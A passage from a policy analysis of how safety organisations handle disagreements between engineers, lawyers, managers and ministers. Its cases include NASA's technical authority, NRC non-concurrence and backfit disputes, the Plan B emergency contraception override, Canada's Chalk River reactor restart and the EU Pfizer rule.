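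This is the reverse of the AI company's problem, because an engineer or safety official may answer a partly legal question without asking a lawyer. NASA could reduce the risk with little extra work by recording next to each requirement any law it implements, and by requiring a written legal opinion before anyone waives a requirement marked this way. Lawyers would decide whether a legal duty remained, while technical staff would still decide whether one valve was safe enough.

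### How NASA changed the board's design

The board described the qualities of a safer organisation without a "detailed organizational prescription", in a passage that NASA quoted when it applied the findings across the agency. NASA's first response was an Independent Technical Authority in the chief engineer's office. According to a status report published by SpaceRef, a task group judged that this met the intent of the board's management recommendations because the shuttle programme no longer directly controlled its technical requirements, which created a check on waivers. This early judgement covered who formally held the power, and could not establish whether they would refuse a waiver when a launch date depended on it.

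NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center to provide what it described as independent testing, analysis and review. This addressed a weakness that a new reporting line alone would not have fixed, because a safety official who cannot check a calculation has little basis for refusing to sign it.

In March 2007, NASA (2007) issued new programme rules that made technical authority part of a wider system of governance. NASA's *General FAQs* gave the purpose as greater accountability and clarity in how management requirements pass down through the agency. The 2024 edition of the rules differs from the board's design in several ways. Technical authority is spread among engineering, safety and medical staff, many of them at the centres, instead of belonging to one body. A mission directorate can fund these staff, as long as nobody can use the money to influence their technical independence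 or threaten their jobs. The board wanted its authority to have nothing to do with cost or schedule, but NASA expects the holders of technical authority to help programmes balance both against safety and technical merit.

NASA says that day-to-day involvement gets technical views to a programme in time, and that the manager should remain responsible for the outcome. This reasonably addresses part of what went wrong with Columbia, when safety staff were short of information and largely silent. A separate office in Washington might have known even less. But the board had also warned that quality inspectors placed inside shuttle processing at Kennedy Space Center could become too "familiar" with the work they were checking, and NASA accepts some of that risk in its design.

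Appointments are probably the weakest point. A programme manager must concur in the choice of the engineer who will hold technical authority over the programme, and could use that power to keep out someone known for saying no. NASA limits this risk by having the engineer's home centre, not the programme, sign the performance appraisal. For the largest programmes, the agency's chief engineer must also approve the appointment. Some engineers have held technical authority and a programme job at the same time. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, from the period of the 2007 rules, barred them from casting the deciding vote on changes or waivers to requirements at their own level unless an engineer without a programme job concurred, citing the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".

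The arrangement changed again in May 2026, when Isaacman (2026) announced in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* that the associate administrator would also become chief engineer and the mission directorates would report directly to the Administrator. He argued that an associate administrator no longer in the missions' line of command could give more objective advice, and that this was more consistent with the Columbia board's conclusions. He also promised the centres enough money to maintain their critical capabilities whether or not a mission was paying for them, which partly addresses the board's concern about funding. The associate administrator had 60 days to recommend ways to strengthen the technical authorities while preserving their independence.

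Isaacman's point about objectivity is reasonable if the associate administrator gives up all his programme duties. Under the 2024 rules, he approved the agreement that commits NASA to each programme, and a chief engineer who still did that would have a stake in the programmes he was checking. Combining the posts also removes a step from appeals. Under the 2024 delegations, an engineer overruled by the chief engineer could appeal to the associate administrator and then to the Administrator. With one person in both posts, the engineer can appeal only to the Administrator, and the mission heads now report directly to him.

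## Lawyers and engineers inside the US nuclear regulator

NASA writes many of the standards that its own programme managers ask to be exempted from, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies legally binding regulations to companies that want to build or run reactors. An NRC engineer who wants a company to install a sturdier pump has to point to a regulation that requires it, so whoever interprets the regulations has a good deal of power over engineering decisions.

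### Who decides and who reviews

Up to five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, head the NRC. They issue regulations and set policy by majority vote, and can review most decisions made below them. The executive director for operations runs the technical staff. Engineers in the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation examine applications, question applicants and recommend findings, and their managers sign many approvals under powers the commissioners have delegated. An individual engineer can decline to sign a draft but cannot refuse a licence.

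The lawyers have a separate chain of command under the General Counsel, who reports to the commissioners, according to the NRC's *Organization and Functions, Office of the General Counsel* (2023), an internal directive. Under a federal regulation, the NRC's *§ 1.23 Office of the General Counsel*, the office interprets laws and regulations and reviews the "legal form and content" of proposed official actions. It also prepares or concurs in regulations, orders and licences. Neither document gives the lawyers authority to decide whether a reactor is safe.

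Under another regulation, 10 CFR 50.3, only a written interpretation by the General Counsel binds the commission, unless the commissioners have authorised someone else in writing. The commissioners may therefore reject a division director's interpretation of a reactor rule, however experienced the director is.

The General Counsel's office also represents the technical staff in licensing hearings and helps the commissioners review the results. Federal law requires the NRC to separate these two roles, so that a lawyer who has argued the staff's case does not then advise the people deciding it.

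The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of outside experts that Congress requires to review applications to build or operate a power reactor. It can criticise a design in public, but the NRC can reject its advice. In 2026 the committee sent the NRC its conclusions and recommendations on the Tennessee Valley Authority's application to build a BWRX-300, a small reactor designed by GE-Hitachi.

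Licensing boards combine legal and technical expertise. The Atomic Energy Act calls for each three-member board to have one member qualified to run administrative proceedings and two with technical or other qualifications suited to the dispute. According to an NRC account, the boards hold hearings on reactor applications and issue initial decisions, which become the agency's final decision subject to internal review and appeal. On a question that is both legal and technical, two engineers could outvote the lawyer. But a board rules only on issues that reach a hearing, and NRC staff settle many questions about what a rule means long before a hearing, in letters to the applicant.

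| Body | What it can decide | What it can only review or advise on |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Findings and approvals delegated to their managers | New regulations and commission policy |
| General Counsel | What a regulation means, in a written interpretation | Staff letters and other proposed actions, for consistency with the law |
| Advisory committee | The content of its own advice | Applications to build or operate a reactor |
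| Licensing board | Disputes in a hearing, subject to review | Nothing outside the hearing |
| Commissioners | Regulations, policy and the agency's final position | Proposals that need an act of Congress |

### Refusing to sign

An NRC employee who disagrees with a draft can file a non-concurrence before the agency acts on it. The employee sets out the objections, supervisors comment, and a manager answers in writing if the employee asks. The file then goes up the management chain with the draft. A non-concurrence can delay a document and force someone senior to give reasons, but that person may still approve the document unchanged.

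NRC employees can file a differing professional opinion to challenge a decision the agency has already made. A panel of at least three people, one of whom the employee may nominate, studies the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a 2017 case in which the panel reported on 5 June and the director of the reactor office ruled on 28 June. The larger weakness of this process is that the manager's own office may have made the original decision. The group objects that the employee's nominee can always be outvoted, but a panel packed with the employee's allies would be no more independent.

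Neither procedure gives an engineer a binding refusal of the kind that holders of technical authority have at NASA.

### The BWRX-300 letter

On 10 September 2024, GE-Hitachi asked the NRC for a "legal interpretation" to support the staff's review of its BWRX-300 safety strategy. The company had submitted the strategy as a topical report, a document that the NRC can review once so that later applicants can cite it.

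The dispute concerned the label "safety-related". NRC regulations apply it to equipment that a plant relies on, during and after the events the plant is designed to withstand, to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it in a "safe shutdown condition", or to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off the site to radiation. Safety-related equipment must meet strict requirements, including a detailed quality assurance programme. A broader class, equipment "important to safety", must also meet quality standards, but not necessarily the same ones.

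Reactor designers also propose limits on the conditions their fuel may experience, and the NRC reviews those limits. A separate regulation requires enough margin to stay within them during normal operation and foreseeable disturbances.

The NRC has blacked out GE-Hitachi's exact question. The text around it suggests the company asked whether keeping the fuel within its limits is part of safe shutdown. If it is, the equipment that does this has to be safety-related. If it isn't, the company might be able to use equipment that meets less demanding standards.

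Managers in the Division of New and Renewed Licenses told the technical staff what position to take in the reply. Two senior engineers, Santosh Bhatt and Ryan Nolan, and a branch chief, Rebecca Patton, refused to concur, and another engineer, John Lehning, helped write their objections. The file, the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025), is 31 pages long, but redactions remove much of the technical argument.

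The engineers' main argument was legal. They wrote that the NRC had interpreted the disputed term consistently over about 50 years of licensing reviews, and cited a 1975 letter to General Electric, guidance from 1978 and later reviews of older plants. In their view, the managers had relied on the regulation's text and ignored its purpose and history. They also argued that the managers' position contradicted a recent NRC decision on another application, and that the precedents GE-Hitachi had cited did not support the company.

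The engineers also objected to the procedure, writing that NRC staff are "not authorized to change or reinterpret regulations". They argued that a new interpretation would affect every operating reactor covered by the rule, so the agency should propose it publicly, invite comments and compare costs with benefits. NRC guidance says that when the agency relaxes a requirement, it must make sure that the public still has adequate protection, and that any loss of safety is typically very small. The engineers had no basis for believing that the managers had checked this.

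The engineers did offer GE-Hitachi alternatives, such as applying for an exemption, which would have left the general rule unchanged and required the company to justify its own design.

### Management's answer

Greg Bowman, a senior manager in the reactor office, rejected the objections on 14 July 2025. A technical expert in the NRC's research office had helped him, and the General Counsel's staff had reviewed the reply for consistency with the law. Bowman said he had thoroughly reviewed the regulatory history and found that the division's managers had considered it properly. He saw only use of the "full flexibilities" that the regulations already allowed, and no relaxation of a requirement.

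Bowman did not think he needed to examine the licensing precedents in detail. Companies sometimes choose stricter criteria than the law requires, perhaps to speed up an application or make a plant simpler to run, but their choices do not make those criteria law. The engineers had said he was contradicting a recent decision. He wrote that the decision had depended on that case's circumstances and set no precedent. He left effects on other reactors to future licensing reviews. The engineers did not withdraw their objection.

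The argument about precedent is good, but it covers only part of the engineers' evidence. If every applicant for 50 years had fitted a second pump, that alone would not prove that the law required two. The engineers also relied on the NRC's own letters, guidance and evaluations, which are better evidence of how the agency understood its rule. Bowman may have dealt with those in his review of the history, but most of that passage is blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell.

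The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that an agency needs public notice and comment to change a regulation, but not to change its interpretation of one. The engineers' procedural argument was therefore right only if the regulation's text ruled out the managers' interpretation. They had a stronger argument when they asked who at the NRC had the authority to adopt a new interpretation, because only a written interpretation from the General Counsel would bind the commission.

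The General Counsel's office did not issue one, at least in the published record. The sign-off sheet attached to the NRC's reply, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Response to Inquiry* (2025), has the entry "NLO w/cmts" beside a lawyer's name. In NRC usage, "NLO" normally means "no legal objection", and "w/cmts" presumably means "with comments". The comments are not in the published file. A lawyer can have no objection to a defensible reading without believing it is the best one.

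The lawyer signed on 11 June, two days before the engineers last updated their objections. It is unclear whether anyone in the legal office considered that update. The draft was titled as a response to a "request for legal interpretation", but the letter sent on 31 July was titled as a "staff response to inquiry". Nobody recorded why the title changed, but the new one fits a letter that gave only the staff's views.

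In the letter, the division's director, Michele Sampson, told GE-Hitachi that the fuel limits do not appear in the definition of "safety-related", though she acknowledged that companies had used the limits to help show a reactor could stay safely shut down. GE-Hitachi would still have to show that safety-related equipment alone could perform every function in the definition, including during foreseeable disturbances. The staff had not relied on the company's precedents, and the letter was not a finding that the BWRX-300 was safe.

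Those conditions matter in judging the managers, who did not approve a reactor and left the safety of the design for a later review. The managers made the legal judgement and the lawyers checked it. Nine other technical specialists and managers signed the letter without recording an objection, so this was not a case of lawyers overruling engineers. The objecting engineers focused mostly on legal history, probably because a purely technical objection would not have answered GE-Hitachi's question.

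The letter was still an override, because it took effect contrary to the staff's recommendation, which had not changed. It is unknown whether it also overrode a safety assessment. The engineers said they knew of no such assessment. Bowman had advice from the research office, but the expert's assessment is not in the file. A surviving fragment of his reasoning includes the phrase "may provide comparable protection", but what was being compared is blacked out.

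The redactions also hide the managers' interpretation of the regulation. They are marked with double brackets, which the NRC normally uses for information a company considers commercially confidential. Withholding design details can be justified, but withholding the meaning of a public regulation is harder to justify, especially when the agency's own engineers believed the interpretation would affect other reactors. Other companies and people living near existing plants can't use or challenge the interpretation without being able to read it.

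NRC staff have since considered a March 2026 revision of GE-Hitachi's safety strategy in their evaluation of a preliminary safety analysis for the reactor. This does not show how much the design relies on the disputed reading, or whether the revision made the dispute less important.

### Byron and Braidwood

Ten years earlier, NRC engineers had tried and failed to impose a stricter requirement at Byron and Braidwood, two nuclear stations in Illinois that Exelon owned. Each station has two reactors.

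The engineers were worried about the safety valves on the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds water and steam and controls the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. If emergency pumps started by mistake, they could fill the tank, and the valves would have to release water instead of steam. A valve not built for water might stick open, which could turn a fairly minor fault into a loss-of-coolant accident.

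The NRC had accepted Exelon's analyses in two earlier approvals, which internal NRC emails date to May 2001 and August 2004. *Braidwood Station, Units 1 and 2, and Byron Station* (Jackson, 2014), a July 2014 memo from the branch responsible for reactor systems, set out the branch's reasons for ordering a change. The NRC sent Exelon the formal demand in October 2015.

The order was a backfit, so the staff would normally have had to justify its cost. They relied instead on the compliance exception, which waives that justification when the NRC is making a plant meet a requirement that already applies to it. In a memo, NRC lawyers quoted the commission's 1985 explanation that the exception was for cases where a licensee had failed to meet "known and established standards" because of an omission or mistake of fact, and not for new interpretations of what counts as compliance.

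So the case depended on whether the NRC had made a factual mistake in 2001 and 2004 or had since changed its mind. The staff said it was a mistake. According to a draft report by the NRC panel that later examined the dispute, the staff argued that the earlier reviewers had believed the valves were qualified to release water when they were not. Exelon appealed in December 2015. William Dean, the director of the reactor office, rejected the appeal in May 2016, and Exelon then appealed to Victor McCree, the executive director for operations.

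McCree ruled for Exelon on 15 September 2016. *Backfit Strategy Developments* (2016), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that he repeatedly acknowledged the technical issues but decided that the case did not meet the test for the exception. He found no omission or mistake of fact, so he concluded that the staff were imposing a new interpretation. The firm advised other companies that an appeal depends on the elements of the backfit rule and that the technical issue "may be secondary".

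McCree's decision removed one legal route for requiring Exelon to act, but it did not establish that the valves would work with water. The staff could still have tried to show that the benefit of a change justified its cost. The NRC did at least examine the risk during the appeal. Its *Response to Exelon Appeal of Backfit Imposed on Braidwood and Byron Stations* (2016) includes a 61-page panel report and a separate 48-page assessment of how often accidents might damage the reactor cores.

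The commissioners then made the lawyers' view of the exception binding on the engineers. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements*, they told managers who make backfit decisions to follow the General Counsel's position and to send the revised guidance to the commissioners for approval. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Key Recommendations for Compliance Exemption to Backfit Rule* (2016) explained that staff could still use the exception if earlier reviewers had misperceived facts or failed to recognise a flawed analysis. Engineers would have to supply the evidence for either, so applying the exception still requires both legal and technical judgement.

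The General Counsel's office had a stronger role here than in the 2025 BWRX-300 case. It gave a reasoned interpretation, the commissioners adopted it, and everyone could see what the staff now had to prove. In the BWRX-300 case, the office apparently raised no objection to someone else's interpretation, and most of the reasoning was not made public.

The two cases also show that it is easier to loosen an interpretation at the NRC than to tighten one. When the staff wanted more from Exelon, the company had two appeals to senior managers. The company and the staff also had an equal opportunity to argue before an independent panel, according to the NRC's 2016 slides, *Facility-Specific & Compliance Backfits*. When managers took a position that their engineers thought weakened a requirement, only NRC employees contested it, a manager in the same office decided, and nobody represented people living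 near a future plant.

Some of that difference is reasonable. Exelon had built and run its plants under NRC approvals, and changing an existing plant can be very expensive. GE-Hitachi had only a design, and opponents may get a hearing when someone applies to build it. But if an interpretation requires less of companies and can apply to other reactors, the NRC should at least publish it and state its effect on safety. Otherwise a later hearing may start from an interpretation that outsiders had no chance to contest.

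### Proposals for faster dissent

*Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) makes recommendations on how the NRC handles dissent and legal advice, based on a private workshop and interviews with former NRC officials. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that wants the United States to build more reactors, published it in October 2025.

The participants thought the dissent procedures were valuable but too slow. A former branch chief said that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without differing professional opinions. But some cases had taken years, and others involved people who only wanted their view on record. Lutz and Cole recommend settling more disagreements without escalation and matching the effort to the issue's safety significance. They also recommend that employees confirm that managers have summarised a differing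 professional opinion accurately, as already happens with non-concurrences.

The report recommends that lawyers and engineers work together on difficult documents from the start. Participants complained that the General Counsel's office had no deadlines when it worked with staff and had become less helpful over the past decade or two. The report also recommends that the commissioners set expected response times and have the lawyers explain legal risks clearly and suggest lawful ways for staff to achieve their aims.

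Early legal advice would probably have helped with the BWRX-300. Engineers began refusing to sign in March 2025, and the legal sign-off came in June. A lawyer involved earlier could have told both sides whether the proposed reading needed a new regulation or a written interpretation from the General Counsel. But advising lawyers to suggest lawful options carries a risk. When managers and engineers disagree about what they want, the staff have no single aim for a lawyer to serve, and a lawyer who helps managers get the result they want is less useful as a check on that result.

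It is sensible to spend less effort on trivial complaints, but someone has to judge a complaint's safety significance first. The BWRX-300 engineers complained that nobody appeared to have done so. If the manager whose decision is in dispute can label the issue minor, the procedure will fail when it is most needed. An engineer outside that manager's division should make the initial judgement and give a short written reason.

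Most of the people Lutz and Cole consulted had helped run the agency. The former positions they list include five commissioners and four executive directors, but only one engineer, one project manager and two risk analysts. Such a group can explain how disputes delay decisions, but is less able to judge how often sound objections get lost.

### Changes since May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. The order required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, reorganise itself, cut staff and revise its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. It also required the agency to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum its statutory duties require and to focus the committee's reviews on new or noteworthy issues.

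Engineers had refused to sign the draft more than two months before the order, so the order did not cause the BWRX-300 dispute. Bowman's decision came seven weeks after the order. He wrote of using modern methods to "reduce unnecessary conservatisms" and cited the NRC's updated mission statement, but neither point shows that the order changed his answer.

The lawyers' formal duties have hardly changed. The NRC's web page *Office of the General Counsel*, as it stood in September 2026, describes them in much the same terms as the regulation. The organisation beneath the General Counsel has gone from six legal divisions in the 2023 directive to four on the 2026 page. The posts of solicitor and deputy general counsel for rulemaking were vacant, as were two of the four regional counsel posts, and the division that advises on regulations and backfits had an acting head. A new branch tracks requests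 for legal help so that lawyers deal with them on time, which is close to what Lutz and Cole had asked for.

The president has now ordered a rewrite of all the NRC's regulations, at a time when the office has no permanent lawyer in charge of rulemaking. The engineers in the BWRX-300 case had wanted the NRC to change its regulations openly instead of reinterpreting them in a letter, and the rewrite could settle many old arguments about what the rules mean. But it also requires lawyers and engineers to examine a great many changes together in a short time.

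Under the order, the advisory committee keeps its statutory review of reactor applications. The cut could matter more for questions that arise before an application, such as GE-Hitachi's. The committee's advice on these questions is optional, and managers decide whether an issue is new enough to ask for it.

The 18-month deadline for licensing reviews may affect dissent more than any change to the organisation chart. The BWRX-300 non-concurrence took about four months from the first refusals to Bowman's decision, which is more than a fifth of that time. Managers would have good reason to settle such a dispute sooner. This would be an improvement if they brought in lawyers and independent engineers earlier, but they could also save time by asking only whether the regulation permits the design and leaving the safety assessment until later.

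## Ministers and legislatures that overrule a safety regulator

The NRC managers who overruled the engineers worked for the same agency as them, but a minister or a legislature can overrule the agency itself, including its head. Whether the law gave them that power is a separate question from whether they had a good enough reason to use it.

Suppose a regulator refuses to let a gas plant operate because a tank might crack, but the statute lets a minister allow it anyway. Her permit is equally valid whether she grants it for a good reason, such as a city needing the gas to disinfect its water, or a poor one, such as an election.

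### Emergency contraception in the United States

Plan B One-Step is a single hormone pill that reduces the chance of pregnancy if a woman takes it within three days of unprotected sex, and it works better the sooner she takes it. In 2011, American women aged 17 and over could buy it from a pharmacist by showing proof of age, while younger girls needed a prescription. That February the manufacturer, Teva Women's Health, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let all girls and women of child-bearing age buy it without a prescription.

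Nobody disputed that Plan B One-Step was safe and effective, but the FDA had to decide whether girls could understand the label and use the pill properly without a doctor. The agency's drug reviewers concluded that they could, and its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, read their analysis and agreed. On the morning of 7 December 2011, she received a memo from Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, directing her to refuse Teva's application. Hamburg (2011), in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step*, reported that she had sent Teva the refusal that day and repeated her view that the evidence supported approval. Sebelius had overridden the FDA, whose assessment had not changed.

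In *Statement by U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Secretary Kathleen Sebelius*, Sebelius objected that Teva's studies did not cover every age at which girls would be able to buy the pill. About 10 per cent of girls can bear children by the age of 11.1, she wrote, and it was common knowledge that the youngest girls of reproductive age differ from older teenagers in thinking and behaviour. In her view, the data did not "conclusively establish" that the pill should be available to all girls of reproductive age.

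FDA staff had already considered that gap. Korman wrote in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, his 2013 ruling on the dispute, that the agency had told Teva it could drop a quota of 11- to 13-year-olds from its study of how people actually used the pill. Very few girls that young seek emergency contraception, and an FDA official thought that results from 14-year-olds could be used in place of theirs. A separate study tested whether girls aged 12 to 17, about half of them 14 or younger, understood the label. Between 83 and 96 per cent of participants understood each of six key points. The younger girls did worse on four of the six, but by no more than 10 percentage points.

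The studies offered little direct evidence on 11-year-olds, which could still have worried a cautious reviewer but does not explain why Sebelius refused the application for everyone under 17. Judge Edward Korman asked the government's lawyer whether the studies were inadequate for all of those girls or only for those under 12. The lawyer replied that the FDA's commissioner could not answer because the decision had been the Secretary's.

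With the word "conclusively", Sebelius had also in effect tightened the limit for one product instead of proposing a stricter standard for all non-prescription drugs. The FDA normally relied on labels to tell people who should not take such a drug. It let shops sell Prilosec, a heartburn treatment, and Alli, a weight-loss drug, without checking the buyer's age, although it had approved neither for non-prescription use by under-18s. Korman pointed out that 12 per cent of Americans over 16 have trouble reading documents such as prescription labels, yet Sebelius had never demanded proof that every buyer of a drug could understand its label.

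### The court's test

The statute makes the Secretary, "through the Commissioner", responsible for carrying out the drug laws, and both sides relied on those words. Sebelius took them to mean that the final decision was hers. Hamburg accepted that in public, though she disagreed about the science. She told an interviewer that Congress had given the Secretary "the actual authority for decision-making in these matters", according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation.

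Korman thought the words meant that the Secretary could not decide alone. He added that she had delegated drug approvals to the commissioner in writing, without reserving a right to intervene in decisions on non-prescription sale. And since 1988 the commissioner had been a presidential appointee whom the Secretary could not dismiss. The delegation argument is the weakest of the three, since an official who delegates a power can usually take it back. Korman left the question open, writing that it was "hardly clear" that Sebelius had the power and that her decision was unlawful even if she did.

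He reached that second conclusion under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a federal court set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". A decision can fail this test if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be explained by a difference of expert opinion. It can also fail if the agency departs from its own settled policy without explaining why.

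Korman refused the government's request for the deference that judges usually give agencies on scientific questions. He reasoned that courts defer to the FDA because of its expertise, whereas this decision went against the FDA's own judgement and came from an official with no special expertise in drugs. On this view, courts need not give the Secretary the deference they give the agency, even when she has the power to make its decision. He also called her motive "obviously political", but held that her reasons failed regardless of motive. The failure of her reasons is the stronger ground for the ruling, because a court can compare stated reasons with the evidence more reliably than it can establish a minister's motive.

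Korman had no authority to reverse the Secretary's order, because Teva had not appealed it and any appeal would have gone to a different court. His case concerned a 2001 petition for non-prescription sale of emergency contraceptives to women of all ages. The FDA had refused the petition five days after Sebelius's order, because it lacked the same data. In April 2013 Korman reversed that refusal and told the FDA to grant the petition within 30 days.

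The government objected that Korman had gone too far. It appealed hours after the FDA had approved the sale of Teva's pill to buyers aged 15 and over, according to RAPS's *FDA Says 'Plan B' Ruling Overstepped Judicial Authority, Endangering Regulatory Process*. The objection had some force, because in 2009 Korman had sent the petition back to the FDA, saying that Congress had entrusted the decision to the agency and not to a judge. By 2013, after twelve years of delay, he no longer trusted the agency to decide in good faith. He was hardly replacing the judgement of the FDA's scientists with his own, since his order matched what they had concluded.

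In June the government proposed to approve Plan B One-Step for all ages and drop its appeal. Korman (2013) accepted the proposal in *Tummino et al v. Hamburg et al*. As a result, no higher court decided in this case whether a health secretary may overrule the FDA on a drug.

### The Chalk River reactor

In Canada, the nuclear safety regulator faced a government that wanted a reactor running. The National Research Universal reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, was about 50 years old in 2007. It made radioactive isotopes that doctors use to diagnose and treat illnesses such as cancer. One member of parliament said it made 70 per cent of the world's supply. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, ran the reactor under a licence from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. AECL had meant to retire it by 2005, but the replacement reactors had serious defects, according to a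 statement to parliamentarians published on openparliament.ca.

Water has to keep flowing through the reactor even if an earthquake or power cut disables the normal electricity supply. The licence therefore required AECL to connect two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply. The commission told the House of Commons that when it renewed the licence in 2006, it relied on AECL's assurance that seven safety upgrades were complete (openparliament.ca, 2007). On 19 November 2007, during a routine shutdown, inspectors found that significant upgrades were missing and that AECL had not connected the pumps to the emergency supply.

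CTV News' *Fired nuclear watchdog boss wants judicial review* later reported that the commission's president, Linda Keen, had ordered the reactor shut. According to the commission, AECL announced the shutdown voluntarily, although the licence also barred a restart.

Justice Roger Hughes of Canada's Federal Court described the next two weeks in his ruling on Keen's dismissal, *Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009). On 27 November, AECL proposed restarting the reactor with one pump connected. The commission replied that this would need a change to the licence, and that AECL would first have to present an adequate safety case (an operator's documented argument that a plant is safe enough) at a hearing. AECL withdrew the proposal on 2 December. On 6 December it said it would keep the reactor shut until it had connected both pumps, but the next day it returned to the one-pump plan. The commission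 offered to shorten its procedures.

On Saturday 8 December the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, asked Keen to convene a hearing at once and approve a restart. She told him she was still waiting for AECL's application. AECL then said it could supply the information by Thursday 13 December.

The nuclear safety statute let the cabinet give the commission binding directives only on broad policy matters, so the cabinet could not order a restart. On 10 December it issued a directive telling the commission to take into account the health of Canadians who depend on medical isotopes. Keen received it at 11 a.m. the next day. That afternoon the government introduced a bill, and the House questioned Keen late into the evening. The bill became law on 12 December, the day before AECL's information was due.

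Canada's Parliament passed a law that let AECL run the reactor for 120 days "despite any conditions of its licence" about earthquake-resistant starters for the pumps and their connection to emergency power. The legal power to do this was much clearer than in the American case, because Parliament had created the commission by statute and could limit its powers by another.

The bill also said that AECL could operate the reactor only if AECL was satisfied that it was safe. Keen told MPs that this amounted to self-regulation and she was not sure the commission would have any oversight during the 120 days, openparliament.ca records. An MP asked whether adding a clause to preserve the commission's authority, in line with a legal opinion the minister had offered, would help, according to another extract on openparliament.ca. The wording of the Act supports the view that the commission kept the rest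 of its authority, since the Act lifted only the conditions it named. But the bill let AECL, which had wrongly reported the work as finished, judge whether it was safe to run the reactor without those protections.

The case for restarting was that patients were already going without isotopes. Brian Day, president of the Canadian Medical Association, asked decision-makers to take full account of the "serious and immediate human health consequences" of the shortage, in a statement read to the House, according to openparliament.ca. The 120-day limit also helped the government's argument, because an earthquake strong enough to disable the pumps is about a third as likely in 120 days as in a year.

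The argument against overruling the commission was that it had not yet received the evidence it needed to judge operation with one pump. According to openparliament.ca, Keen told MPs that AECL had still been promising two pumps on 6 December, and that the commission was ready to review an amendment. If the emergency supply failed to keep water moving after an earthquake, those exposed would include neighbours who had no say in the trade-off.

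David Anderson, a government MP, asked Keen whether the commission had studied the risk to life of leaving the reactor shut. She said that it understood the need for isotopes, openparliament.ca reports. The exchange raised a legal question, because the commission's statutory task was to prevent "unreasonable risk" from nuclear energy, and a risk might be reasonable if refusing it would harm more people. Judge Williams had made a similar argument about energy shortages in the American case on adequate protection. The cabinet's directive answered the legal question, but only hours before the government moved to bypass the commission.

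Parliament was entitled to accept a small extra risk from the reactor to avoid a serious shortage of isotopes. But it needed estimates of both harms to choose well, and the regulator was still waiting for information to estimate the risk from the reactor.

### Removing the regulator's president

On 27 December Lunn wrote to Keen that he was considering recommending her removal as president. He blamed the commission for not starting the process that would let the reactor reopen, and for not changing its approach after the directive. Keen replied on 8 January 2008 that he had not accused her of misconduct. She asked for an independent review. A week later the cabinet removed her as president, saying she had failed to take the initiative "using the means at her disposal". It left her on the commission as an ordinary member, at about the same salary.

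The government's argument had some merit because the commission could change a licence on its own initiative, but without AECL's evidence the commission would have had little to examine at a hearing. The complaint about the directive was weaker still, because Keen received the directive on the day the government introduced the bill.

Keen challenged her removal in court and lost in April 2009. Members of the commission held office "during good behaviour", so the cabinet needed cause to remove them, but the statute did not specify the president's tenure. The judge, Hughes, ruled that Keen had served as president "at pleasure", based on the terms of her letter of appointment and the implication of an earlier ruling on a similar statute. Someone who serves at pleasure is entitled only to notice and a chance to respond, and Keen had received both.

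Hughes also considered the dismissal as if the presidency had carried the same protection as membership. On that basis, he wrote, the government had shown "a clear lack of fairness", and Keen's letter had adequately answered any suggestion of bad behaviour. The cabinet won because it could dismiss her without proving fault. The court did not decide whether the commission had handled the reactor well or whether restarting it was safe.

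### The EU rule on departing from expert advice

European Union law's rule for officials who can depart from scientific advice comes from *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002. Farmers were feeding animals virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic, to make them grow faster. Denmark asked for a ban, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that this use posed no immediate risk to public health there. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, banned it anyway because it feared that bacteria resistant to the drug would spread from animals to people.

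The court held that the committee's opinion did not bind the Council, because scientists only advise the political institutions, which are responsible for the decision. But an institution that disregards such an opinion must give specific reasons, and their scientific level must be "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion. It can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of similar weight. It can also use the parts of the committee's reasoning that it accepts. The court found that the Council had met this standard and upheld the ban.

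The rule applies to disagreements about evidence. How much risk the public should bear remains a political choice, although EU institutions may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Neither the American nor the Canadian government was subject to the rule, but it is a useful test of what each did.

Sebelius would probably have failed the *Pfizer* test. She disagreed with the FDA's reviewers about whether findings from older girls applied to younger ones, but she answered their analysis with common knowledge. The *Pfizer* rule would have required her to explain, with evidence, why the reviewers were wrong to rely on 14-year-olds. She could have asked the FDA or outside experts for a further opinion on the youngest girls. She would also have had difficulty answering the FDA's advisers, who voted 27 to 1 in 2003 that a study of the two-pill version applied to its likely users in general. Refusing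 13- to 16-year-olds would have required separate reasons. She could instead have accepted the science and said openly that she wanted a wider safety margin for young girls, but she would then have had to name a harm that the margin would prevent. Korman observed that she never did.

Chalk River fits the rule less well because the regulator had no finished opinion on the one-pump plan that the government could contradict. The regulator did have the safety case behind the two-pump condition. To depart from that condition under the *Pfizer* rule, the government would have needed a comparable technical analysis of running the reactor without it for 120 days. If the government also relied on the harm to patients, it should have added doctors' estimates of that harm. The government might have had much of the reactor evidence by waiting one more day, if AECL had met its own deadline.

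A court could not have forced Parliament to do this, because legislatures generally do not have to give scientific reasons for their laws. The government could still have published the comparison with its bill and asked the commission for a written opinion on it. If there was too little time, the Act could have required both within the first few weeks and provided that permission to operate would lapse if they did not arrive.

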